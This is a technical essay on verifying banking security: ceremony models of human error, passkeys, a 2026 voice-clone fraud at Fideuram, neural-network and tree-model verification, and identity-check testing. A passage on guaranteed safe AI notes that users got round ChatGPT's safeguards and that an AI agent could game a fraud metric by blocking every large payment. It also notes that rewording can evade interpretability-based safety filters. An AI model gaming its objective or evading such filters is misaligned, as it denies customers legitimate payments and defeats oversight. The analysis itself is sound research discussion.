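The EMV proofs cover only the equipment. If a customer signs a paper receipt, the standard leaves it to the cashier to compare the signatures. *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (Ellison, 2007) introduced the term "ceremony" for a protocol together with the people who take part in it. A ceremony includes what people read on screens, what they tell each other, and any objects carrying data that they hand over. Protocol designers call such exchanges "out-of-band", meaning that they happen elsewhere and are someone else's responsibility. Ceremony design includes these exchanges, and a ceremony counts as secure only if it also withstands social engineering, the manipulation of people.

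*X Men*, a paper on methods for analysing ceremonies, explains why ordinary protocol tools are not enough. These tools let the attacker do anything in their power, but model every other person and computer as following the specification exactly. Neither model fits a customer who copies a code without reading the text above it.

In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) filled this gap with a formal model that runs in Tamarin. They define a human error as any departure from the person's role in the protocol, whatever the reason. An infallible person never departs from the role. A skilled person knows the role but can make a fixed number of slips, like the nurses and operators in Bolton and colleagues' work. An untrained person does not know the role and may send anything they know to anyone, or believe anything they receive. No protocol can keep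 a password secret if an untrained person knows it, because they may give it to an attacker who asks.

Most customers know a few rules but not the whole procedure, so Basin and colleagues concentrated on a rule-based person, who is untrained except for certain rules that they always obey. The study uses four kinds of rule:

- Never reveal a certain item, such as a private key.
- Reveal it only to one named recipient, over a protected channel.
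- Never accept a certain kind of item, such as a link to a software update.
- Whenever certain details appear, compare them with what you already know.

### Which logins survived

The researchers applied the model to six ways of logging in with a phone or another personal device. They assumed that the attacker controls the customer's computer but not her device, and can recruit any number of other untrained people. For each method, they asked whether the bank could be sure that the customer, or at least her device, had recently taken part in the login. They also asked whether the bank could be sure that a message, such as a payment order, came from her. The researchers extended several methods that did not originally handle such messages.

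The table gives the results for an untrained customer and the rule, if any, that would make the guarantee hold.

| Method | What the customer does | Login | Payment order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Scans a coded image with her device and types the one-time password it displays | She took part | Fails unless she compares the details |
| Google 2-Step | Types her password and a code sent to her phone | She took part | Fails unless she compares the details |
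| One-time password by text message | Types the code from her phone | She took part | Fails unless she compares the details |
| MP-Auth | Types her password on her device instead of the computer | Fails unless she types it only there | Fails under all four kinds of rule |
| MP-Auth with a verification code | As above, then copies a code shown beside the payment | As above | Fails unless she compares the details |
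| Phoolproof | Chooses the bank and enters the payment on her phone, which signs both | Her device took part | Holds |
| Sound-Proof | Keeps her phone near the computer while both record background noise | Her device took part | Fails even if she is infallible |

In the original version of MP-Auth, the device displays the payment and the customer presses OK. An untrained customer may press OK without looking, and none of the four rules prevents this. Basin and colleagues replaced the button with a fresh code, shown next to the payment details, so the customer has to look at the screen and copy the code to continue. She can still ignore the details, but this small change protects a customer who always checks them.

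Phoolproof does best on payments because the customer enters the order on a device that the attacker doesn't control. The phone signs the order, and the infected computer can only pass it on. Many people now make and confirm payments on the same phone. If malware infects that phone, the assumption of a clean second device fails.

The guarantees are also weaker than they may sound. If a fraudster persuades a customer to read a texted code aloud, the customer has taken part in the login, so the login guarantee holds even though the fraudster gets in. If she enters a payment into Phoolproof because a stranger told her to, the bank correctly concludes that the order came from her. The study covers her intentions only through assumptions. In the payment example, these are that she wrote the details on paper before starting and that the note reflects what she wants. If a fraudster dictated the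 note, comparing it with the screen will not protect her.

A later paper, *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, examines combinations of mistakes more systematically. It arranges combinations of four human threats in a lattice, a diagram ordered from fewer threats to more, and uses Tamarin to check a ceremony against each combination. A designer can then see how much misbehaviour the ceremony tolerates before a guarantee fails.

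### Passkeys and payment codes

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The bank's server holds the public key, and the customer's device or password manager holds the private one. When the customer logs in, the server sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the website's identity, which the browser supplies. A customer can't read a private key aloud to a fraudster, because she never sees it. If she visits a fake site, the browser supplies that site's identity, and the real bank would reject the signature. The equipment therefore enforces two of the rules from the human-error study, about keeping secrets and checking the recipient.

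FIDO2 is the family of standards behind passkeys. One part, WebAuthn, governs the exchange between website and browser, and another, CTAP, connects the browser to a separate device such as a security key. Barbosa, Boldyreva, Chen and Warinschi (2021), in *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*, proved that WebAuthn authenticates correctly. They could prove the CTAP version then in use, CTAP2, secure only against a weaker attacker, and proposed a stronger replacement. Bindel, Cremers and Zhao (2023), in *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, extended the analysis to newer versions and to the step where the device verifies its user.

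These proofs are computational, unlike Tamarin's symbolic proofs, which assume that signatures can't be forged. Computational proofs show how the protocol's security depends on its signatures and other cryptographic ingredients, by proving that anyone who could impersonate the customer with more than a tiny probability could also forge a signature or break another ingredient.

Neither kind of proof turns a login into consent to a payment. An ordinary passkey signature covers the random number and the website, but not the amount or payee. European law closes this gap with a rule called dynamic linking, set out in the European Commission's 2018 technical standards on customer authentication. For online payments the rule has four parts:

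- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to both.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either must invalidate the code.

The last three are agreement properties, and the repaired three-message protocol satisfies them because its tag covers the payee and the amount. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard built on WebAuthn, similarly adds the payment details to the data that the passkey signs. A researcher can prove such properties of the messages, but the first part depends on what the customer notices, which the bank can measure but not prove.

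### Eleven transfers from Fideuram

On 23 February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message from a number he did not know. Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that the sender posed as Intesa's chief executive and said a lawyer would call about the secret purchase of a foreign bank. The voice on the call was an AI imitation. The supposed lawyer sent eleven documents, including a power of attorney that appeared to carry the chief executive's signature, and then the details of the accounts to pay. That day, someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive told the head of treasury to expect "urgent and confidential" orders from the chairman. Eleven transfers followed, totalling more than 95 million euros.

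Much of this account comes from unnamed people. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two sources familiar with the matter, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said about 53 million euros had been recovered and about 36 million was still missing. Open quotes a Milan judge's seizure order that gives the loss as 39.5 million. Reuters' sources said neither the chairman nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

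il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows the first report in Corriere della Sera, adds that the fraudsters did not need to break into any computer system. If that is right, agreement held between Fideuram and the banks that received the money. The orders came from Fideuram, for the amounts and accounts that its own staff had entered. Drawing the whole event as a ceremony shows where authentication was missing.

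| From | To | What the recipient had to go on | Genuine sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intesa's chief executive" | Chairman | A name on a message from an unknown number | No |
| "The lawyer" | Chairman | A familiar voice, emails and documents | No |
| "Fideuram's chief executive" | Head of treasury | The person's own claim | No |
| Chairman | Treasury | An order from the real chairman | Yes |
| Fideuram | Foreign banks | The bank's payment systems | Yes |

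The failed assumption was that senior people can recognise one another by name, manner and voice. Il Giornale reports that the chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice. A bank makes the same assumption when it treats a phone call as an authentic channel, one on which nobody can pose as someone else. Voice cloning makes the call an insecure channel in the Dolev-Yao sense, because the attacker can say anything in anyone's voice.

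A second assumption was independence. Banks often require two people to take part in a large payment so that a fraudster would have to deceive both. Here the fraudsters did so with stories that supported each other. Calling the chairman back would not have exposed the fraud, since the real chairman would have confirmed the order. The treasury needed to reach the real chief executive of Fideuram or Intesa on a number it already had. La Verità's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* makes a similar point, that one call to Intesa's chief executive or the real lawyer could have ended the deception. It also notes that the chairman was a non-executive director without operational duties, and that it is still unclear which levels of approval were involved. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether staff broke Fideuram's rules or the rules allowed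 the transfers.

The human-error study suggests a rule that staff never accept payment instructions from an unregistered number or address. But the rule works only if staff obey it when a superior appears to demand secrecy and speed. A stronger design would hold every transfer above a certain size until an executive outside the conversation had signed the amount and payee on a registered device. Even if the fraudsters had convinced both the chairman and the head of treasury, they would still have lacked a valid signature. This design would slow payments, including some that are urgent and genuine.

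Even this design fails if the fraudsters deceive the person who signs. La Verità describes a separate case from May 2026 in which a bank manager authorised 23.8 million euros of transactions because of emails that seemed to come from a colleague. A signature from her device would have proved only that she approved them. At Fideuram, an alarm raised after the money had left limited the damage. il Giornale credits the bank's internal controls, and Open also mentions a warning from the Portuguese bank about suspicious transactions. A Chinese bank then blocked more than 40 million euros and returned it.

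### If the cryptography fails

Every proof described here also assumes that nobody can forge a signature or a tag without the key. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the RSA signatures that EMV cards produce and the elliptic-curve signatures that many passkeys use. NIST has therefore standardised replacements that rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Codes based on a shared secret key, such as the tag in the three-message protocol, are much less exposed to quantum attack.

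A better attack on lattice problems could weaken both methods. As a backup, NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method that relies on hash functions, which condense data into short fingerprints. Its security does not depend on lattices, but its signatures are much longer.

The older RSA and elliptic-curve signatures will remain in use for some time. NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) would disallow them only after 2035.

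None of this changes the symbolic proofs, which hold for any scheme whose signatures nobody can forge. But during the move to new signatures, phones, cards and servers may have to support both old and new kinds for some years, and an attacker who controls the network could try to make them use the old kind. Researchers would have to add the choice of signature to their models and prove the protocols again.

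## What can be proved about a neural network

A protocol proof can show that the result of a face check reaches the bank unaltered, but not that the result is right. The result comes from a neural network, a program that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into a score through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, and a large network has millions of them, so nobody can check the network by reading it. After training, though, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, and researchers can prove some things about it.

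### Small changes to a picture

Most of these proofs concern local robustness. Take an input *x*, say a photograph, and a small distance ε (epsilon). The network is locally robust at *x* if its decision stays the same for every input within ε of *x*:

decision(*x′*) = decision(*x*) whenever ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. Digital images commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2/255 each value can change by up to two steps, which few people would notice. Even a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. With five choices for each, 5¹²²⁸⁸ pictures lie within that distance, which is too many to test them all.

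The property matters because attackers can often find a tiny change to an input that flips a network's decision. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A fraudster might use one to pass a face check with a picture that any human reviewer would recognise as the wrong person.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. If a network accepts some pictures and rejects others, there is a boundary between the two groups, and a picture close enough to it will fail the robustness test. A proof of local robustness therefore has to be for a particular *x* and ε.

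### Bounds and case splitting

Most of the networks in this research are built from a simple unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A toy network with two inputs and two of these units shows how the proofs work:

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

The network accepts an input if *f* is positive. At *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.1, *f* is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it accepts. With ε = 0.1, *x*₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ anything from 0 to 0.2. To prove robustness, we have to show that *f* is positive over that whole square.

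Bound propagation works out the range of possible values at each step. The first ReLU receives something between 0.2 and 0.6 and leaves it unchanged. The second receives something between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible difference is then 0.2 − 0.3, which gives

*f* ≥ −0.1

This proves nothing, since it allows a negative value, but it doesn't reveal a fault either. The first term is smallest when *x*₁ is 0.4 and the second is largest when *x*₁ is 0.6, so the two extremes cannot occur together. The method does not account for this because it treats each range separately.

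Case splitting recovers the connection by looking at the second ReLU in its two states:

- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5, the ReLU is on, and *f* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2*x*₂. Since *x*₂ is at most 0.2, *f* ≥ 0.1.
- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is below 0.5, the ReLU is off, and *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Since *x*₁ is at least 0.4, *x*₂ must be below 0.1, so *f* ≥ 0.3.

Every input falls under one case or the other, so *f* is always positive. The first ReLU needs no split because it is on throughout the square.

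Many tools first try a better kind of bound, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe under the name CROWN. It carries a linear formula in the original inputs through the network, where the simpler method carries only a range. If a ReLU's input *z* runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, its output never rises above the straight line

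*u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

In the toy network *l* = −0.1 and *u* = 0.3, so the second ReLU is at most 0.75(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.4). Subtracting this from the first term gives *f* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 0.3, which is never less than 0.05. So the linear bound proves the property without any splitting. At larger distances it fails too:

| ε | Interval bound on *f* | Linear bound on *f* | True minimum of *f* | Verdict |
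|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Robust |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.06 | Robust, but only splitting proves it |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.02 | Not robust |

In the last row, a complete search returns a counterexample, *x*₁ = 0.34 and *x*₂ = 0.26.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin call the bounding methods sound but incomplete, meaning that the methods never confirm a false property but may end without an answer. Case splitting always reaches an answer if given enough time. The leading tools combine the two by computing bounds, splitting a case only if its bounds are inconclusive, and then computing bounds for the two halves.

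The difficulty is how long verification can take, because a network with 50 undecided ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a thousand trillion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit Reluplex, a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, with proving that robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and one that did would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

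The proof works by encoding a logic puzzle as a neural network, and one of the standard benchmarks for verification tools does the same. Each input stands for a statement, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One part of the network checks whether the inputs satisfy the puzzle, and another checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input can pass both checks only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind. The theorem doesn't rule out fast proofs for real face checks, since they aren't encoded puzzles, but it does mean that success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another.

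### What the tools can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verification tools every year since 2020. For each problem, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must return a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and settled 3,108 problems.

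A success rate of 94 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants vote on which problem sets count towards the main track, and 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. A deliberately basic entry, which looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits a problem into cases, settled 46 percent of the problems.

The networks vary enormously in size:

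| Task | Weights | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 |
| Classifying images into 100 kinds | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |

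Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, so the last row is less impressive than its number of weights makes it look. The transformers are tiny because this design, which language models also use, is much harder to bound. Their designers cut them to two or three layers.

Certified accuracy is a more demanding measure than the number of problems solved. It is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool also proves robustness. One group of problems in the competition uses six image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of them for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5 percent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. For ε = 8/255 the figures were about 57 and 35 percent. About 5 percent of the 60,000 proof attempts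 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A bank that trained its face check to be provable might therefore make many more mistakes on genuine customers, which would make the access requirement harder to meet.

The tools also contain bugs. One of the 2026 entrants gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, partly because of a late programming error, and even the winner gave one. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples, and in the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* reports faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers.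 Rounding is also a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers at every step.

### Faces and sentences

The 2026 competition had no benchmark for matching faces, but *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) covers a network that takes two photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same person. The study used 100 pairs of celebrity photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. For each pair, the method gradually altered one photograph, for example by turning the face, and divided the path of changes into segments. It then added up the lengths of the segments on which the network's decision provably stayed the same. This gives a lower bound on the share of the changes that do not affect the decision.

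Turning a head is a much more realistic change than moving every pixel by two steps, but a second network, trained to generate faces, produced the altered pictures. The guarantee covers only faces that network generates, and a real customer turning her head in a dark kitchen may look different.

Language models are even harder to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, from input to output, and believe nobody had done this before at that size. Their bounds across several layers are weaker than a strict proof because they rest partly on an error estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. On a version with 355 million weights, the method certified 41 percent of cases, although attempts to break the property suggested that it might hold in up to 91 percent. Each sample took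 about 45 minutes.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues also covers only very small changes to the input. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. At their typical settings, Zhang and colleagues let those numbers change by only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word. No other real sentence lies within that range, so the proof does not cover a fraudster who rewords a message.

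A language model's output often changes when its input is reworded, so it often cannot be proved to stay the same. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym and found that GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21 percent of cases. They built regions containing sets of synonyms, but verification tools could not track these regions through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff checked one layer at a time.

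The competition's sentence classifiers avoid the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A language model turns each sentence and many paraphrases of it into points with 30 coordinates. The tool then has to prove that a small network gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing them. This could be useful for filtering messages to a bank's chatbot. But a paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate may land outside the box.

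### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer is much more common than any other, a small change to the original input cannot change it, because the noisy copies of the two inputs overlap so much.

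Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability *p*, which is more than one half. The answer then cannot change within the distance

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

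If σ = 0.25 and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies of a selfie "same person", then with 99.9 percent confidence *p* is at least 0.993, and *R* is about 0.62. Each value in a 64-by-64 colour picture can then change by about 1.4 of the 255 brightness steps, if the change is spread evenly.

The calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks far too large for bounds or case splitting. But the guarantee applies to the vote, so the bank would have to run its network 1,000 times for each login, and each time the guarantee would have up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Noise of that strength also shifts a typical value by around 64 steps, which blurs the details that distinguish one face from another. A smaller σ would preserve those details but reduce *R*.

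### Fraud scores from decision trees

Fraud scores often come from decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about a payment, such as whether it exceeds 1,000 pounds or whether the payee is new, and each path ends in a number. The model combines the numbers from many trees. Gradient boosting is among the most popular techniques in practice, according to *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019). Training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the trees' numbers.

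Some useful properties of these models are easy to prove. One is monotonicity, for example that another failed login never lowers the risk score if everything else about the payment stays the same. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) proves the same kind of property for a 100-tree model of earthquake damage, namely that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Comparing two inputs across the entire model took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately was faster, at under a second per tree, and all 100 passed. This proves the property for the whole model because the model adds up the trees' numbers, and the total cannot fall if none of those numbers falls.

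This shortcut can fail on a monotone model. For example, one tree might add 5 points after a third failed login while another subtracts 2. The total still rises by 3, but the second tree fails its check, so the bank would have to return to the slower comparison.

Robustness is harder to prove. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed that verifying a single tree takes time proportional to its size, but verifying many trees together is NP-complete. A small change to a payment may move it to a different endpoint in several trees at once, and the verifier has to find the worst combination that a single payment could reach. Chen and colleagues also developed bounds that work on models with hundreds of deep trees.

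How a model combines its trees also affects how easily it can be verified. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) tested whether scores always stay in a plausible range. Random forests, which average their trees, passed within fractions of a second, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it and simple bounds therefore suffice. Those bounds were too loose for gradient boosting, and a more exact search was hampered by the huge number of possible paths.

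A bank still has to choose properties that it wants its model to have. A good model might break the rule that a larger payment is never less risky, because fraudsters often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase. The bank also has to decide which inputs count as close. A payment of 501 pounds is close to one of 500 pounds, but two account numbers that differ in one digit may belong to an honest customer and a fraudster.

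### No formula for the same living person

A proof of local robustness guarantees that a network will give the same answer for every input nearly identical to a given one, whether or not that answer is correct. If a face check wrongly accepts an impostor's photograph, a proof of local robustness at that photograph guarantees that the check will also accept every nearly identical picture of the impostor.

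Certified accuracy adds human judgment, because people have labelled the test pictures. But the guarantee covers only pictures within a short distance of each one. If a customer's kitchen is 10 percent darker than yesterday, a pixel with brightness 200 drops by 20 steps, far outside a distance of two steps. The bank could run a verifier on her new selfie, but nobody has labelled it, so the bank would learn only that the decision is stable, not whether it is correct.

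The bank wants to prove "this is the same living person", but nobody knows how to write that as a formula over pixels. Rewriting the network as ordinary code wouldn't help, since the code would need the same formula. For liveness, no formula over pixels alone can exist. An injection attack that replays a customer's genuine video from yesterday may deliver exactly the same pixels. Any rule that uses only the pixels would then give the same answer on both days, even though the customer was present only on the first. The bank can add a fresh challenge, such as asking the customer to turn her head, but the rule then depends on something other than the pixels.

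"This payment is fraudulent" has the same defect. A customer who sends 900 pounds to a new payee may be buying a sofa, or may be following a scammer's instructions over the phone. The transaction fields can be identical in both cases, because the bank did not hear the call.

So researchers prove a substitute for the real requirement, such as stability under small changes to the input, a monotone score, or correct answers on the output of a face generator. A substitute can still be useful, since stability would block one method of attack and monotonicity would rule out some absurd scores. But a better verifier does not narrow the gap between the substitute and the real requirement.

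Some researchers hope to find the missing concept inside the network, in internal signals that people can interpret. Ladner and Althoff tested a common method, which trains a simpler network to imitate part of a language model and gives each of the simpler network's signals a readable label. A safety reviewer might block a request if the signals for "pathogen" were active. In one of their examples, a change of wording that kept the meaning replaced those signals with ones about workplace culture. They also proved limits on how much small rewordings can change the signals. Of the 20 strongest signals in the layer they examined, only two or three could be proved to remain among the strongest, which makes such signals a poor basis for a specification.

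### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Seshia, argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should still have to provide quantitative guarantees. Its framework includes a world model, which a formula over pixels lacks, to describe how the system's outputs affect people and things. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model and safety specification resemble the environment and specification of ordinary verification, but the safety specification can refer to outcomes such as "the account holder lost money". The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

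Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing cannot rule out failures nobody has thought of. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system may also change the conditions it was tested in, which makes the test results out of date. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, human drivers may grow used to it and drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade as engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports theory in general more than proof in particular, since bridge engineers also rely on measured strengths and safety margins.

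One practical objection is that strong guarantees take a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this but reply that AI could do most of the work. Vibecheck's second place in 2026 gives that reply some support. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal tools still work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, lists scale and the lack of real-world validation among the persistent gaps. Newcomb and Ochoa excluded papers on cybersecurity, so their review offers little evidence about bank defences.

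Even if proofs were easier to produce, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" is vague, and that a measurable stand-in may fail once a system optimises for it. An AI agent told to minimise reported fraud, for instance, could succeed by blocking every large payment. They suggest that engineers could write narrow rules by hand, choose cautious rules that are stricter than necessary, or learn a specification from data, although they admit that even unlimited data may fit several specifications equally well. They add that nearly every approach to AI safety has to define its goal, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to theirs. That is fair, but a proof needs the definition in advance, whereas a test can rely on a person to judge each case.

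One task considered easy enough to start on is building a machine that provably nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. A bank could prove this today for much of its software. The rule refers to credentials because nobody can formally specify that the person logging in is the right one.

People are also the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They propose modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring the rule to hold for every one. The earlier example of an analyst who could press any key used this kind of model. Such a model cannot be used to prove the authority requirement, because the set would include customers who obey fraudsters.

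The broadest objection is that the world may be too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. But this doesn't establish that people could inspect the model, and they rank an opaque learned simulator near the bottom of their own scale. A better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *q* at each step, a rule proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

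(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a bank's model assumes that the face check never accepts an impostor, but the check actually accepts one in every 10,000 who try. Over 10,000 such attempts, the guaranteed probability that no impostor gets through falls to about 37 percent. The bank has to measure the error rate, *q*, by testing the check on real faces and realistic fakes, because the proof does not establish it.

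## What testing can show about an identity check

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone. She photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie, and the bank's software runs four checks. The document check tests whether the licence is genuine, and the face match tests whether the selfie shows the person in the licence photograph. The liveness check tests whether a live person was in front of the camera, and the capture-integrity check looks for signs that the pictures did not come from that camera.

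An attacker rarely has to beat all four. A forger who puts his own photograph on a fake licence passes the face match and the liveness check honestly, because he is a live person who looks like his picture. Other attacks depend on other stages:

| What the attacker uses | Stage that has to stop it | NIST's limit |
|---|---|---|
| A forged document with his own photograph | Document check | 10 percent of forgeries accepted |
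| A stolen document and his own face | Face match | 1 false match in 10,000 |
| A stolen document, and a mask or video of its owner held up to the camera | Liveness check | Under 7 percent of fakes accepted |
| A stolen document, and a video of its owner fed in behind the camera | Capture-integrity check | No number |

The limits come from the part on new users in NIST's 2025 guidelines, SP 800-63-4. A single error rate for the whole check would mean little because the attacker chooses the row.

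### Documents

NIST lets document software accept up to 10 percent of forgeries and reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents. Its limit for false face matches is a thousand times stricter. NIST also requires the identity-checking service to compare the applicant's details with reliable records, but a forger can pass this check by copying a real person's details.

Even 10 percent is hard to achieve. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran tests in Maryland called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven document checks met the minimum standards for both forgeries and genuine documents. Another rejected 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries. A third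 accepted forgeries more often than genuine documents, at more than 10 percent and fewer than 3 percent respectively.

The genuine documents came from two states, Maryland and California, and a DHS laboratory helped supply the forgeries. A bank that accepts passports from 50 countries can't assume the same rates for those passports. NIST requires a service to test every type of document it accepts.

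Many passports avoid part of the problem because they contain a chip with a digitally signed copy of the holder's photograph. A phone can read the chip and software can check the signature, but a valid signature does not show who is holding the passport. NIST exempts such cryptographic checks from its error limits for document images. Their security depends on the kind of protocol proof described earlier.

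### Matching a selfie to a photograph

Testers compare pairs of pictures of different people to estimate the false match rate, the share of pairs whose similarity score reaches the threshold *t*. They compare pairs of pictures of the same person to estimate the false non-match rate, the share of pairs that score below *t*.

Both rates describe single comparisons, whereas false acceptance and false rejection describe a complete check, which may include several tries. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO2 passkey standards, also certifies face checks. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limits an applicant to five complete checks. If an impostor had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of passing each check, he would have about a 1-in-2,000 chance of passing at least one of the five.

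Scores from different algorithms have no common scale. Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because with either algorithm a threshold low enough to accept the pair would let through fewer than one impostor in two million. With a 2014 algorithm, such a threshold would have let through 48 percent of impostors. A vendor's claim about false matches is therefore of little use without the false non-match rate at the same threshold.

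ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for biometric tests, covers how to recruit volunteers, run comparisons and report errors, but other bodies set the pass marks. NIST allows at most 1 percent false non-matches for new users and recommends a limit of 5 percent for logins.

Both rates may be worse in use than in laboratory tests. FIDO's volunteers are motivated, know the system and may practise beforehand, so an applicant using the app for the first time may do worse. The laboratory varies the lighting and pose but does not have to test every environment that makes rejections more likely. To imitate impostors, it simply compares one volunteer's selfie with another's document, and it should leave out identical twins. FIDO warns that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

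NIST's face evaluations run algorithms on stored photographs. The tests for false non-matches in *FRTE Demographics*, for example, compare airport immigration photographs with high-quality portraits. These evaluations help compare algorithms, but they leave out the phone, the app and the applicant.

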